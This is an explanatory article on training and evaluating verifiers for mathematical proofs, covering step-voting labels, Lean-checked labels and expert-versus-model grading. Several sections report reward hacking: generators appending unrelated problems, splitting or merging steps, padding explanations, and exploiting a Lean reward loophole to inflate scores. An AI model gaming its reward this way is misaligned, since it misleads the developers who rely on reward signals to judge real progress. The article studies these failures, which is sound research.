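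A model can learn a good deal from its own repeated checks, so the method does not need a bigger model to do the labelling. When Qwen2.5-14B did the checking itself, step voting still reached 65.1, while the same model without this training scored 52.2.

ProcessBench's problems mostly have short answers, so it is an uncertain guide to proofs. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is closer, with human labels on every step of solutions to open-ended problems. Three models that checked their own solutions there judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would match the share it had written correctly, so the result shows only that the models flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones. Rahman and colleagues did not test their model on open-ended problems.

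### Did seeing the answer hurt?

Surprisingly, labels from a model with the correct answer did worse than labels from a model without it. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. A labelling model that knows the correct answer tends to approve flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and to reject sound steps when it is wrong. In the example above, a checker that knows the answer is 1 has less reason to check step 1 closely.

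This may well happen, but the table doesn't show that seeing the answer did harm. One check with the answer scored 2.5 and 3.4 points higher than one check without it. It scored lower only against sixteen checks without the answer, and the team apparently ran just one check per solution with it. A fair comparison would use sixteen checks with the answer, which the paper doesn't report.

Evidence from proofs is mixed on whether a reference solution helps. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested this while choosing a model to grade olympiad proofs. Adding a reference solution to the marking scheme made the grades less accurate in all three set-ups, though by less than a tenth of a point out of seven, judged against Gemini 3 Pro's grades. The verifier in OPV, by contrast, did better with a reference solution. A full solution contains steps to compare, which a final answer does not.

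### What the vote failed to correct

Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions by hand, without seeing the automatic labels. Step voting matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

Voting removed more than half of the disagreements with the hand labels. But if each check were right 76% of the time and erred independently, a majority of sixteen would be right about 99% of the time. Apart from any mistakes in the hand labels, the remaining 11% disagreement must therefore come mostly from errors that many checks share, which more votes would not fix. The agreement figure also doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms.

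### Using the model as a reward

The team then used the process reward model that writes reasons to train a small generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to solve problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if the reward model's final verdict was "yes" and the format was right, and 0 otherwise. The team also trained the same generator with a reward for matching the known final answer. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 34.5% before training, 43.9% with final-answer rewards and 47.4% with rewards from the process reward model.

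On each of the two AIME contests (a US competition with 30 problems a year), this lead is only one extra problem solved. But the lead across the six benchmarks is still about 3.7 points when scores are averaged over sixteen attempts per problem, so luck on single attempts doesn't explain it.

The choice of generator is another reason for caution. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) warn that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen some of the benchmark problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the model could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the problems in MATH-500, one of the six tests. In one experiment, even random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21 points. Reassuringly, Rahman and colleagues saw no improvement from random rewards, and their lead held on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release.

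Training on final answers alone rewards solutions like the one that cancels the 6s, while a process reward model can reject them. This may explain the lead, but the team did not test it directly. They did find that the written reasons mattered. The version that only marks steps reached 44.1%, despite its higher ProcessBench score. Accuracy on a fixed set of solutions was therefore a poor guide to the model's usefulness as a reward.

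### How the generator exploited the reward

The 47.4% depends on rules that the team added after earlier runs went wrong. In those runs, the generator learned to end its answer with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The process reward models then assessed that problem and gave full reward. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on real tests fell to nearly zero. The team stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer, with nothing after it.

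Models that judge proofs have a similar weakness. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of automated grading on university-level mathematics, models often gave partial credit to sound proofs of unrelated theorems. GPT-5.2 Pro gave one such proof a quarter of the marks. *QED* (2026) reports a subtler mismatch, in which proof-writing systems prove a slightly altered problem.

Rewarding individual steps caused a different problem, because the generator could raise its reward by changing how it divided a solution into steps. In one version, the reward was 0.6 for a good verdict plus 0.4 times the share of steps marked correct. A failed solution with five steps, two of them wrong, earns 0.4 × 3/5 = 0.24. If the generator splits the three correct steps into eighteen, the same mathematics earns 0.4 × 18/20 = 0.36. In training, one solution grew from 19 steps to 39 as the generator spelled out simple additions.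 Another formula, which divided the reward by the number of steps, led the generator to pack everything into a single step.

The team avoided these problems in its main runs by rewarding only the overall verdict. They also tried penalties on the number of steps, combined with a rule that reinforces a step only if its mark agrees with the verdict on the whole solution. This combination scored about three points higher on the three benchmarks they used to compare reward formulas.

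When the team rewarded the generator for agreeing with the majority vote of its own sixteen answers, training collapsed after about 150 steps because the generator learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Voting worked for labelling because the solutions were already written and no model could learn to influence the vote.

### Why a small error can take over

A simple model shows how training can turn a rare error into the usual output. Suppose 20% of a generator's proofs are valid, 79% have ordinary flaws, and 1% have a flaw that the verifier always misses. The verifier accepts 90% of the valid proofs and 10% of those with ordinary flaws. It is right 89% of the time on this mixture, so it would score well on a test.

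Suppose each unit of training multiplies the share of each kind of proof by $e^r$, where $r$ is the verifier's acceptance rate for that kind, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

| Units of training | Valid proofs | Ordinary flaws | Flaws that fool the verifier | Proofs the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 27% |
| 5 | 87% | 6% | 7% | 86% |
| 30 | 50% | under 1% | 50% | 95% |
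| 60 | 5% | under 1% | 95% | 99.5% |

At first, reward and proof quality rise together. Later, the reward keeps rising while valid proofs almost disappear, because the verifier accepts deceptive proofs slightly more often than valid ones. If it accepted deceptive proofs only 80% of the time, valid proofs would eventually become more common than deceptive ones. A verifier that wrongly rejects many valid proofs therefore also makes exploitation more likely.

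On very hard problems, where a proof generator has the most to learn, it may write no valid proofs at all. A deceptive flaw then only has to be accepted more often than ordinary flaws to spread, so even a 20% acceptance rate would be enough.

Random errors mostly just slow learning, as *Rate or Fate?* argues. If the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether a proof is valid, the advantage of valid proofs shrinks from 1 to

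$$1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate},$$

which is 0.8 for the verifier above if no flaw is special. Gupta and Joshi draw a general conclusion from the literature: the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the generator can find the error and repeat it. In one experiment they review, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing one particular word brought accuracy down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

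Occasional correct labels can help. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model gained reward while its answers got worse, and audits with the true labels reversed the decline. But Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which preventing collapse required a trusted judge on every second training step. Experts could not check proofs that often. Each step of QED-Nano's training involved 1,024 proofs, which would take about 100 hours to read at six minutes each.

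### An experiment with an exact true score

Researchers rarely know the true quality of a model's outputs during training, so they can't see exactly when the reward stops matching it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem by using a task other than proofs. Its models had to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. The policies cover 124,416 possible situations, few enough for software to compute exactly which facts determined each decision. A good explanation cites those facts and leaves out irrelevant ones.

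One over-generous verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. It did not penalize extra facts, so the generator, a model with 4 billion parameters, learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. After 150 training steps, the verifier's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average. With a different over-generous verifier, the verifier's score ended at 0.974 and the true score at 0.692.

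The harm appeared in all ten repeat runs and was statistically clear in seven, although its size varied. The task is very different from mathematics, but a proof verifier could have the same fault if it checks that a proof contains the necessary arguments and ignores any false or irrelevant ones.

Before training began, Arunkumar and colleagues could also predict which verifiers would cause trouble by measuring how often each one preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores tended to be too high. For proofs, experts would have to supply the true rankings, but a few hundred comparisons would cost much less than having them grade during training. The test would still miss flaws that the generator has not yet learned to produce.

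### Stronger verifiers and stronger generators

Better verifiers reduce the damage. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two verifiers on medical questions. With the weaker one, the generator's results on an outside test peaked at step 200, and it had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. With the stronger one, results kept improving until the end of training.

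However, a verifier that is strong enough at the start may not remain strong enough. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested one verifier on solutions from different generators. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, whose mistakes were harder to spot because its reasoning was more consistent. Neither generator had been trained against this verifier, and such training would probably lower the rejection rate further.

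Extra training on verification does not guarantee protection against exploitation either. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers did well on fixed tests of mathematics but became easier to exploit after fine-tuning. ScalePRM's process reward model is also fine-tuned. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using process reward models directly as rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31% in one of its runs. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that off-the-shelf judges were also easy to exploit on grade-school problems.

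### Evidence from proof training

There is less direct evidence from proofs. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M3 model to write proofs, with a verifier's score as the main reward. In an earlier training cycle, a verifier with a single set of grading rules had rewarded long, neatly formatted proofs that independent review then rejected. The company's announcement, also titled *MaxProof*, lists false acceptances and reward hacking among the immediate challenges of this kind of training.

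The team responded with a verifier that has several layers of defence against false acceptances. Searching over many candidate proofs, M3 then scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USAMO, both at gold-medal level. So training against an imperfect verifier can produce a very good proof generator, at least when the developers expect the generator to exploit the verifier and work to prevent it.

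Qu and colleagues looked for exploitation in QED-Nano, a proof generator with 4 billion parameters, and found no clear sign of it. An experienced evaluator read a sample of its proofs and agreed with the automatic grades on most problems, although those grades were sometimes slightly too high. The one large disagreement was over a computation-heavy solution with an algebraic error and too many gaps.

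This is encouraging but incomplete. The evaluator compared those proofs with grades from Gemini 3 Pro, but the generator's training reward came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The review could therefore show that Gemini had not given flawed proofs too much credit, but not how often gpt-oss-20b had. During training, gpt-oss-20b also had a marking scheme for each problem, which a verifier for unsolved problems would lack.

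Even mechanical checking can be exploited. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs software can check. Around the 80th training step, the share of proofs that passed jumped because the model had found loopholes in the reward function. Training resumed from that step with a repaired function, which effectively suppressed the cheating.

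## LeanPRM: labels from a formal proof checker

Voting could not remove the errors that ScalePRM's sixteen checks shared. In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instead took step labels from the proof checker Lean. Their method, LeanPRM, used no expert labels. The verifier it trains is given only ordinary language, never Lean.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. A user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. Most users build on Mathlib, a shared library that held more than 160,000 theorems in late 2024 (Avigad, Commelin and colleagues, 2024, *Anatomy of a Formal Proof*).

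People rarely write out every logical inference. They write tactics, which are commands for steps such as expanding brackets or substituting one side of an equation for the other, and each tactic fills in the chain of inferences for its step. Some tactics are long and complicated programs, but *What is the kernel?* explains that nobody has to trust them, because a small program called the kernel checks what every tactic produces.

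The bad proof that √2 + √3 is irrational would fail here. Mathlib contains a theorem that looks like the proof's false sentence: if a sum of two numbers is irrational, at least one of them is irrational. In *irrational*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, a beginner posting as vxctyxeha (2025) tried to use this theorem backwards to prove that √2 + √7 is irrational, and Lean rejected the step.

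### A line of Lean for every sentence

Translating an ordinary proof into Lean, the obvious way to check it, can remove the mistakes that the check should find. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that uses language models to translate students' linear algebra proofs into Lean. Experts found that the tool had changed the meaning of 22 of 117 incorrect steps, but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. Often the tool had fixed a small slip, such as a missing transpose, because Lean would not otherwise accept the statement.

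LeanPRM has a model write the informal and Lean versions of a proof together. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started from about 17,800 theorem statements that already existed in Lean, mostly competition-style algebra, inequalities and number theory. For each one, Claude Sonnet 5 (or Claude Opus 4.8, in an earlier subset) wrote a proof in numbered steps, each pairing a sentence with the Lean step that carries it out. The two fit together fairly naturally because, as *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) notes, each tactic corresponds to one or more steps of an informal proof.

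The model wrote each proof in one go without seeing Lean's response, because the team wanted its mistakes, and with feedback it would have repaired them or given up. The team didn't ask for mistakes, so they are more natural than the bugs that contractors planted for CriticGPT. Some are obvious, though. In one training example, the model has to find a number larger than an arbitrary bound, tries 1, and writes that this is the weak point. The team had filtered out proofs in which the model flagged errors with words like "unjustified" or "false", but the filter missed this one.

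Lean then checks the proof in order. Every step before the first failure gets the label "correct", and the failing step and everything after it get "incorrect".

The paper's main example is a six-step proof about groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and flips of a triangle. Step 5 is the claim that conjugating $x$ by $y$, which means forming $yxy^{-1}$, gives back $x$. This is true only if $xy = yx$, which the proof does not justify. For the triangle, the claim is false when $x$ is a 120° rotation and $y$ is a flip, because $yxy^{-1}$ is then a rotation in the opposite direction. Steps 1 to 4 are therefore labelled correct, and steps 5 and 6 incorrect.

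### When only the code is wrong

Lean can also reject a step that is mathematically correct. One of the model's proofs shows that if $d$ divides $n$, then $2^d - 1$ divides $2^n - 1$. It relies on the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but the Lean line cites this fact in a form the installed version of Mathlib does not accept. This is a formal failure, because the sentence is right and only the code needs fixing. The group-theory proof, by contrast, contains a mathematical error, and repairing its code would not supply the missing reason.

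Models that could prove a result in ordinary language used to fail often at writing the proof in Lean. In *FATE* (2025), experts judged 71 of DeepSeek-R1's 100 ordinary-language proofs correct on a set of hard algebra problems, but none of its Lean proofs passed, even with 64 attempts per problem. For 70 of those 71, the accompanying Lean code invented or misused library theorems. *LeanCat* (2025) sorted failures in another branch of algebra by hand and also had to separate bad mathematical strategies from syntax errors and invented library entries. Models now write much better Lean, but a method that labels thousands of proofs still needs an automatic way to tell mathematical errors from Lean errors.

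LeanPRM gives this job to a second model, which reads the theorem, the steps and Lean's error message. If the model attributes the error to syntax, it can patch the code once without changing the mathematics, and LeanPRM keeps the proof only if the patched version passes. If the model attributes the error to the mathematics, it identifies the first bad step and assigns one of ten error classes. The model also discards proofs in which the sentences and the code describe different arguments.

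Four of the ten classes, such as applying a library theorem whose formal conditions don't hold, contained mostly formal failures, so the team removed all flawed proofs in those classes. The final corpus has 10,634 proofs, 6,370 labelled correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 step labels and no human annotation.

A proof's source predicts its label in LeanPRM's data, as it did in ProofVerifier's training set. About 94% of the proofs from Lean-Workbook are labelled correct, compared with 25% of those from NuminaMath. The team repeated proofs with the rarer label in each source until it had equal numbers of correct and flawed proofs. Recognising the source no longer helps a verifier predict the label, but the verifier trains on the few hundred flawed Lean-Workbook proofs many times.

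### Why the reward multiplies

The verifier reads the theorem and the numbered sentences, writes out its reasoning, marks each step and gives an overall verdict. For a flawed proof, let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that it marks correct, and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it marks incorrect. The reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,V,$$

where $V$ is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a valid proof, the product is replaced by a 1 if the verifier marks every step correct and a 0 if it doesn't. Malformed answers earn nothing, and neither do verdicts that contradict the step marks.

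In the group-theory proof, suppose the verifier misses the unjustified claim in step 5 and flags only step 6. It has marked all four correct steps correctly and one of the two incorrect ones, so

$$r = 0.7 \times 1 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65.$$

The table compares this with other answers to the same proof.

| Steps marked incorrect | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
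| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Marking every step correct or every step incorrect gets one share completely right and the other completely wrong, so the product is zero. If the team had averaged the two shares, marking all six steps incorrect would have earned 0.65 without reading the proof. Constant answers can still earn reward on some proofs. If the first step is wrong, "all incorrect" is the right answer. A verifier that accepts everything also earns full reward on valid proofs, which averages to 0.5 when half of the proofs are valid.

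Step labels also reduce the problem of invented flaws. If each of the three sentences in the √2 + √3 proof is a step, the first is correct, the second is false and the third depends on the second. A verifier that rejects the proof because "√3 is rational" objects to the first step, so $R_c$ is zero and it gets only 0.3. DeepSeek's original reward would have given it 1. But nobody checks the written reasoning, so a verifier that flags the second sentence for a ridiculous reason still gets the full reward.

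### Lean's labels against PRM800K's

To test the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, one on LeanPRM and the other on PRM800K's human labels. Both copies had the same training settings and 500 updates. LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs kept out of training, and a verifier gets credit for a proof only if its mark for every step matches the label.

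| Test | Measure | Untrained | PRM800K's human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | All steps marked right | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.7% |
| Hard2Verify | Balanced accuracy | 37.1% | 63.1% | 72.8% |
| IMO-GradingBench | Balanced accuracy | 53.8% | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| PRMBench | First error located | 42.5% | 43.3% | 47.4% |
| ProcessBench | F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The test in the first row favours LeanPRM because it came from the same pipeline and proof-writing models as the training data. LeanPRM's leads of more than nine points on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence, because both benchmarks use human judgments of open-ended solutions and its training data included nothing from either.

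Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, so a verifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of olympiad proofs, the verifier trained on PRM800K scored only slightly higher. It accepted about 79% of the proofs, although human graders had given full marks to only 30%. The Lean-trained verifier was better but still weak. When choosing among sixteen proofs of the same problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. An 8-billion-parameter version scored about the same as the 4-billion one on most tests.

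Training the model to solve problems didn't help either. A third copy, trained on NuminaMath problems, improved from 30.0% to 47.5% accuracy at solving such problems, but its score on LeanPRM-Bench stayed at 48.3%.

So training on formally checked labels seems to carry over to ordinary language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2026) had already found that labels from formal logic and theorem proving improved step judges on informal mathematics and some quite different reasoning tasks. Most uses of Lean in training are more direct. For example, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards a model step by step for writing Lean.

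These results don't settle how useful expert labels are in general, because PRM800K's annotators marked solutions to short-answer problems, so the two training sets differ in the kind of writing as well as in who labelled it. A fair comparison would have experts label LeanPRM's own proofs. Human labels did help when they were on real proofs, as in the Open Proof Corpus. The team also didn't train on LeanPRM's proofs with labels from an ordinary model judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from Lean's labels and how much from training on proofs at all.

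On ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K, the verifier trained on human labels scored eight points higher than the one trained on Lean's labels, which made almost no difference. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the gap comes from different standards, because ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, while LeanPRM marks the first step that isn't justified. In a longer training run, the number of times the verifier flagged a step before the one people had marked rose from 158 to 236 and then 379. This fits their explanation, but the training data changed during the run, and a verifier trained on too many false "incorrect" labels would also flag earlier steps more often.

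### Sound steps labelled as errors

Such labels are open to doubt. Before the final filtering, the team had Claude Opus 5 read a sample of proofs without seeing their labels, and it gave a usable answer for 99 of them. It disagreed with the label on only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

This imbalance is expected from Lean, because a proof passes only if the whole formal argument is right but can fail for many reasons unrelated to mathematics. The experts who checked LeanSide found the same pattern. The tool reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct student proofs and rejected 40 of 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully. It passed only one faithfully translated wrong step, which it had mistaken for a repeated fact and never sent to Lean.

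The final filter came from a second audit, in which Claude Opus 5 judged 30 flagged steps from each of six error classes. It considered 77% to 93% of the steps in the four formal classes sound, so the team removed those classes. The team kept the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, where it considered 13 of 30 steps sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say the steps judged sound in these two classes are mostly correct steps that failed for formal reasons and that the second model had misclassified.

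Those two classes make up about half of the flawed proofs that remain. If 43% of their flagged steps are sound, then more than a fifth of the flawed proofs in the corpus, possibly over 900, have their "first error" marked at a sound step, even if every other class is labeled correctly. Some of these proofs may contain a real error further on, but the verifier still learns to reject a sound step.

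No expert checked any of this. The auditor comes from the same company as the models that wrote the proofs, and it may have marked some bad steps as sound. On LeanPRM-Bench, its verdicts matched every step label on only about 80% of the proofs. Without an expert's review, we can't tell how many of the disagreements are the auditor's mistakes.

One published example suggests that some are not. It is among the 26 benchmark proofs that all four frontier models mislabelled, and concerns 1,985 different numbers with no prime factor above 25. The proof sorts the numbers into 512 types, so that two numbers of the same type multiply to a perfect square. Step 5 claims that any $n$ such numbers contain at least $(n-512)/2$ separate matching pairs. This step is labelled an unjustified assumption, but the written argument for it looks sound. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share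 a type, so that pair can be set aside and the argument repeated.

The error seems to be in the paired code, which counts the square roots of the products instead of the pairs. Different pairs can have the same root, since 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both equal 4². The prose doesn't rely on that count until step 6, where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected. If the error is in the code, both models were right and the benchmark marked them wrong, so the 26 shared "mistakes" are weaker evidence of a common blind spot than they appear.

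### What Lean adds, and what it leaves to people

Lean's advantage over a vote is that its verdict doesn't depend on how well a proof is written. Another of the 26 proofs has to produce two numbers at which a certain sum is zero, but after nineteen steps it introduces a new symbol and stops. All four frontier models accepted every step. Lean did not, because the theorem was still unproved. A model with this weakness might have passed the proof in all sixteen votes.

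The trained verifier lacks this reliability. The longer-trained version accepted a proof that Lean and all four commercial models had rejected, in which an algebraic identity had a wrong coefficient. The labels also depend partly on a model, which checks whether the sentences match the code and whether a failure is mathematical.

The code must match the sentence because Lean checks only the statement it receives. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, point out that a strong prover can bypass a local flaw by proving something broader. If the last line of the √2 + √3 proof came with code that instead squared the sum, the code would pass even though the sentence rests on a false claim. LeanPRM's instructions tell the proof writer to match each sentence to its own line of code and not to hide the main argument in one automatic tactic.

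FaithSieve breaks a proof into small inferences and uses Lean's result only if the formal statement is close enough in meaning to the original. On 350 algebra and number theory problems with expert-verified labels, it correctly identified the first wrong step, or that there was none, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 judging the proofs directly. Some of the gain may come from breaking up the proofs rather than from Lean, but the result shows that formal evidence can help even when experts supply the answers.

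The range of problems Lean can be used on also depends on its library, Mathlib. In FATE's hardest set, 38% of the problems used definitions that Mathlib lacked in 2025. Lean also cannot check whether a formal theorem means what its author intended, which becomes a serious issue in research mathematics.

The hardest thing to judge with Lean is whether a true step has enough justification. Suppose a proof says "$n^3 - n$ is always divisible by 6" without giving a reason. The claim is true because $n^3 - n$ is the product of three consecutive whole numbers. If the model pairs the sentence with a tactic that can find this argument, Lean accepts it and the step counts as correct. With a weaker tactic, Lean rejects it and the same step may count as an error. The label then depends on the choice of tactic, whereas a reader would judge whether the claim needs a reason.

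Whether the sentence needs an argument depends on the reader. A number theorist would accept it as written, but an instructor might have set the problem to see that argument. For LeanSide, Guo and colleagues had to build the course's marking scheme into the system, because a proof could be formally valid and still skip a step that students were supposed to show. One student also found that Lean had verified a step only because both sides reduced to 0 = 0, which was not the student's intended reason.

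## Expert graders and automated judges on the same proofs

An expert grading a proof has to decide whether steps need more justification, find the errors, judge how much each one matters and, if another expert disagrees, help settle the final mark. Several studies have given the same proofs to experts and to models, so we can look at most of these tasks separately.

### Measuring agreement on marks out of seven

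In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared two experts with 20 models on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. The team planted flaws in correct solutions, matching each flaw to a deduction in the marking scheme. Logical gaps were the most common flaw, followed by misapplied theorems. The two experts independently marked every solution from 0 to 7, with the marking scheme and a correct solution shown beside it. They then went through their disagreements and agreed on a final mark for each solution.

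Counting identical marks is a crude way to compare graders, because it treats a difference of one point like a difference of seven. The team's main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which takes the size of each difference into account:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D}{D_0}.$$

Here $D$ is the average squared difference between two graders' marks for the same proof, and $D_0$ is the expected value of $D$ after one grader's marks are shuffled at random among the proofs. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. A grader who gives every proof the same mark gets 0, because shuffling identical marks leaves $D$ unchanged.

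In this invented example, two graders mark four proofs that an expert has already marked.

| | Expert | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proof 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Proof 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Proof 4 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Identical marks | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| $D$ | | 0.5 | 12.25 |
| $D_0$ | | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| Kappa | | 0.96 | 0.16 |

Grader C matches the expert more often than Grader B does, but gives a perfect proof zero points, and that one mistake reduces Grader C's kappa almost to zero.

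### Weighing how serious a flaw is

The two experts' marks had a kappa of 0.76. The marks were identical on only 58% of the solutions but within one point of each other on 85%. The team also had two experts check 50 flawed solutions that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The experts gave identical marks only about half the time but never differed by more than a point. So even with a marking scheme, experts often differ by one point, but much less often by two or more.

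No model reached 0.76. The table gives a selection. Each model's mark is the rounded average of 16 attempts. "Materials" means the reference solution and the marking scheme.

| Grader | Kappa with materials | Average difference with materials, in points | Kappa without materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert against the other | 0.76 | 0.62 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
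| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 1.44 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 1.88 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 3.10 | 0.03 |

The best models are close to the experts when judged by kappa alone. With only 48 solutions, the true value behind a measured kappa of 0.69 could be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.8, so the difference from the experts' 0.76 could easily be chance. The other measures show a clearer difference. The best model's marks were on average about twice as far from the experts' marks as the experts' were from each other, and the correlation with the experts' marks was at most 0.72, compared with 0.89 between the experts.

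Two details suggest that the kappa comparison understates the experts' reliability. The team compared each expert with the other, whose marks also contain mistakes, but compared the models with the final marks, which were settled after the experts had discussed their disagreements. An expert measured against the final marks would probably score above 0.76. The 0.76 is also oddly low. With a correlation of 0.89 and nearly equal averages, the formula gives 0.76 only if one expert's marks were almost twice as spread out as the other's. Otherwise, the team must have calculated kappa some other way, perhaps separately for each problem.

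So experts were better at judging how serious flaws were, at least compared with models up to early 2026. It is hard to tell how quickly this advantage is shrinking. GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4o, which gave nearly everything high marks, but Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study also included none of the strongest models of late 2026.

Part of the gap also seems to come from how the models were asked to grade. Ospanov and colleagues had a model first argue for each of the eight possible marks, then rate how fair each mark was, rating the most promising marks most often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 under a majority vote to 0.63, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already good, barely improved. The procedure relies on the reference solution, so it wouldn't work on an unsolved problem.

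A model judge and human experts can give similar total scores but disagree about what went wrong. In *GTBench* (2026), a graduate-level test of graph theory, a model judge gave GPT-5 82% on one group of questions and human experts gave it 81%. But the judge's agreement with individual experts, measured by kappa, was only 0.48 to 0.64. On one topic, the experts classified the main errors as hallucinations, while the judge attributed the errors in the same answers to a wrong choice of algorithm.

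### What the reference solution and marking scheme are worth

The best kappa was 0.69 with the materials and 0.53 without them. Across the 14 models tested both ways, the average correlation with the experts' marks fell from 0.50 to 0.39 when the models had only the problem and the solution. The same pattern had already appeared in ProofBench, the set of expert-scored proofs from 2025.

Surprisingly, the average size of the models' errors was about two points with or without the materials, but the direction changed. With the materials, the models gave about 1.5 points too many on average, and without them about half a point too few. A marking scheme lists what a good solution achieves, and a weak grader can tick off an item because the solution contains the right words.

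In two examples, the models gave flawed solutions much higher scores with the materials than without them. One solution to the third problem bases its whole argument on an irrelevant definition, and the experts gave it 0. Without the materials, Qwen3-8B identified this flaw and gave the solution 0.85 on average. With them, it gave 5.75, including credit for three items in the marking scheme whose supporting claims it had rejected before. The experts gave another solution to the same problem 1 point. Without the materials, GPT-5 mini gave it 2.9 on average and objected that a key inequality had no clear derivation. With them, it called the inequality "clear and valid" and gave the solution 7 points on all 16 attempts.

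Ospanov and colleagues picked these examples because the gap was large, and most of the stronger models benefited from the materials. GPT-5's kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.59 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.43 to 0.68. The materials can still hurt small models. GPT-5 mini had the highest kappa of any model without them, and its kappa fell by 0.1 when it got them.

For unsolved problems, the automated judges' scores without the materials are the relevant ones. The experts always had the materials, so the study can't show how much of their 0.76 depended on having a correct solution to refer to. Measuring that would require experts to grade with only the problem and the candidate solution, which would take them much longer.

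### Finding errors with plenty of time

The experts in *Hard2Verify* had more time to find errors. The paper collected solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent olympiads. Filtering left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Mathematicians working for Turing, a company that supplies training data, labelled every step as correct or incorrect. A step counted as incorrect if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier one, or used a result without properly stating or supporting it.

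In an initial pilot, the researchers labelled three solutions, compared results with the annotators and revised the instructions. For the full set, one annotator labelled each solution and reviewers then checked it in three rounds, while the researchers spot-checked batches. The whole process took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution. ProofVerifier's undergraduates spent about six minutes per proof.

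The annotators also had the official solutions, which the models did not. The labels therefore reflect the work of several people who had a correct solution and far more time than a grader normally gets. They don't show how well one expert would do alone, and the main text doesn't report a single expert's accuracy or how often the annotators agreed.

In October 2025 tests against these labels, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 58.9% on whole solutions, not far above the 50% that a verifier would get by accepting everything. OpenAI's o3 reached 83.2% and GPT-5 reached 89.7%. The weaker models failed mainly because they approved almost every step.

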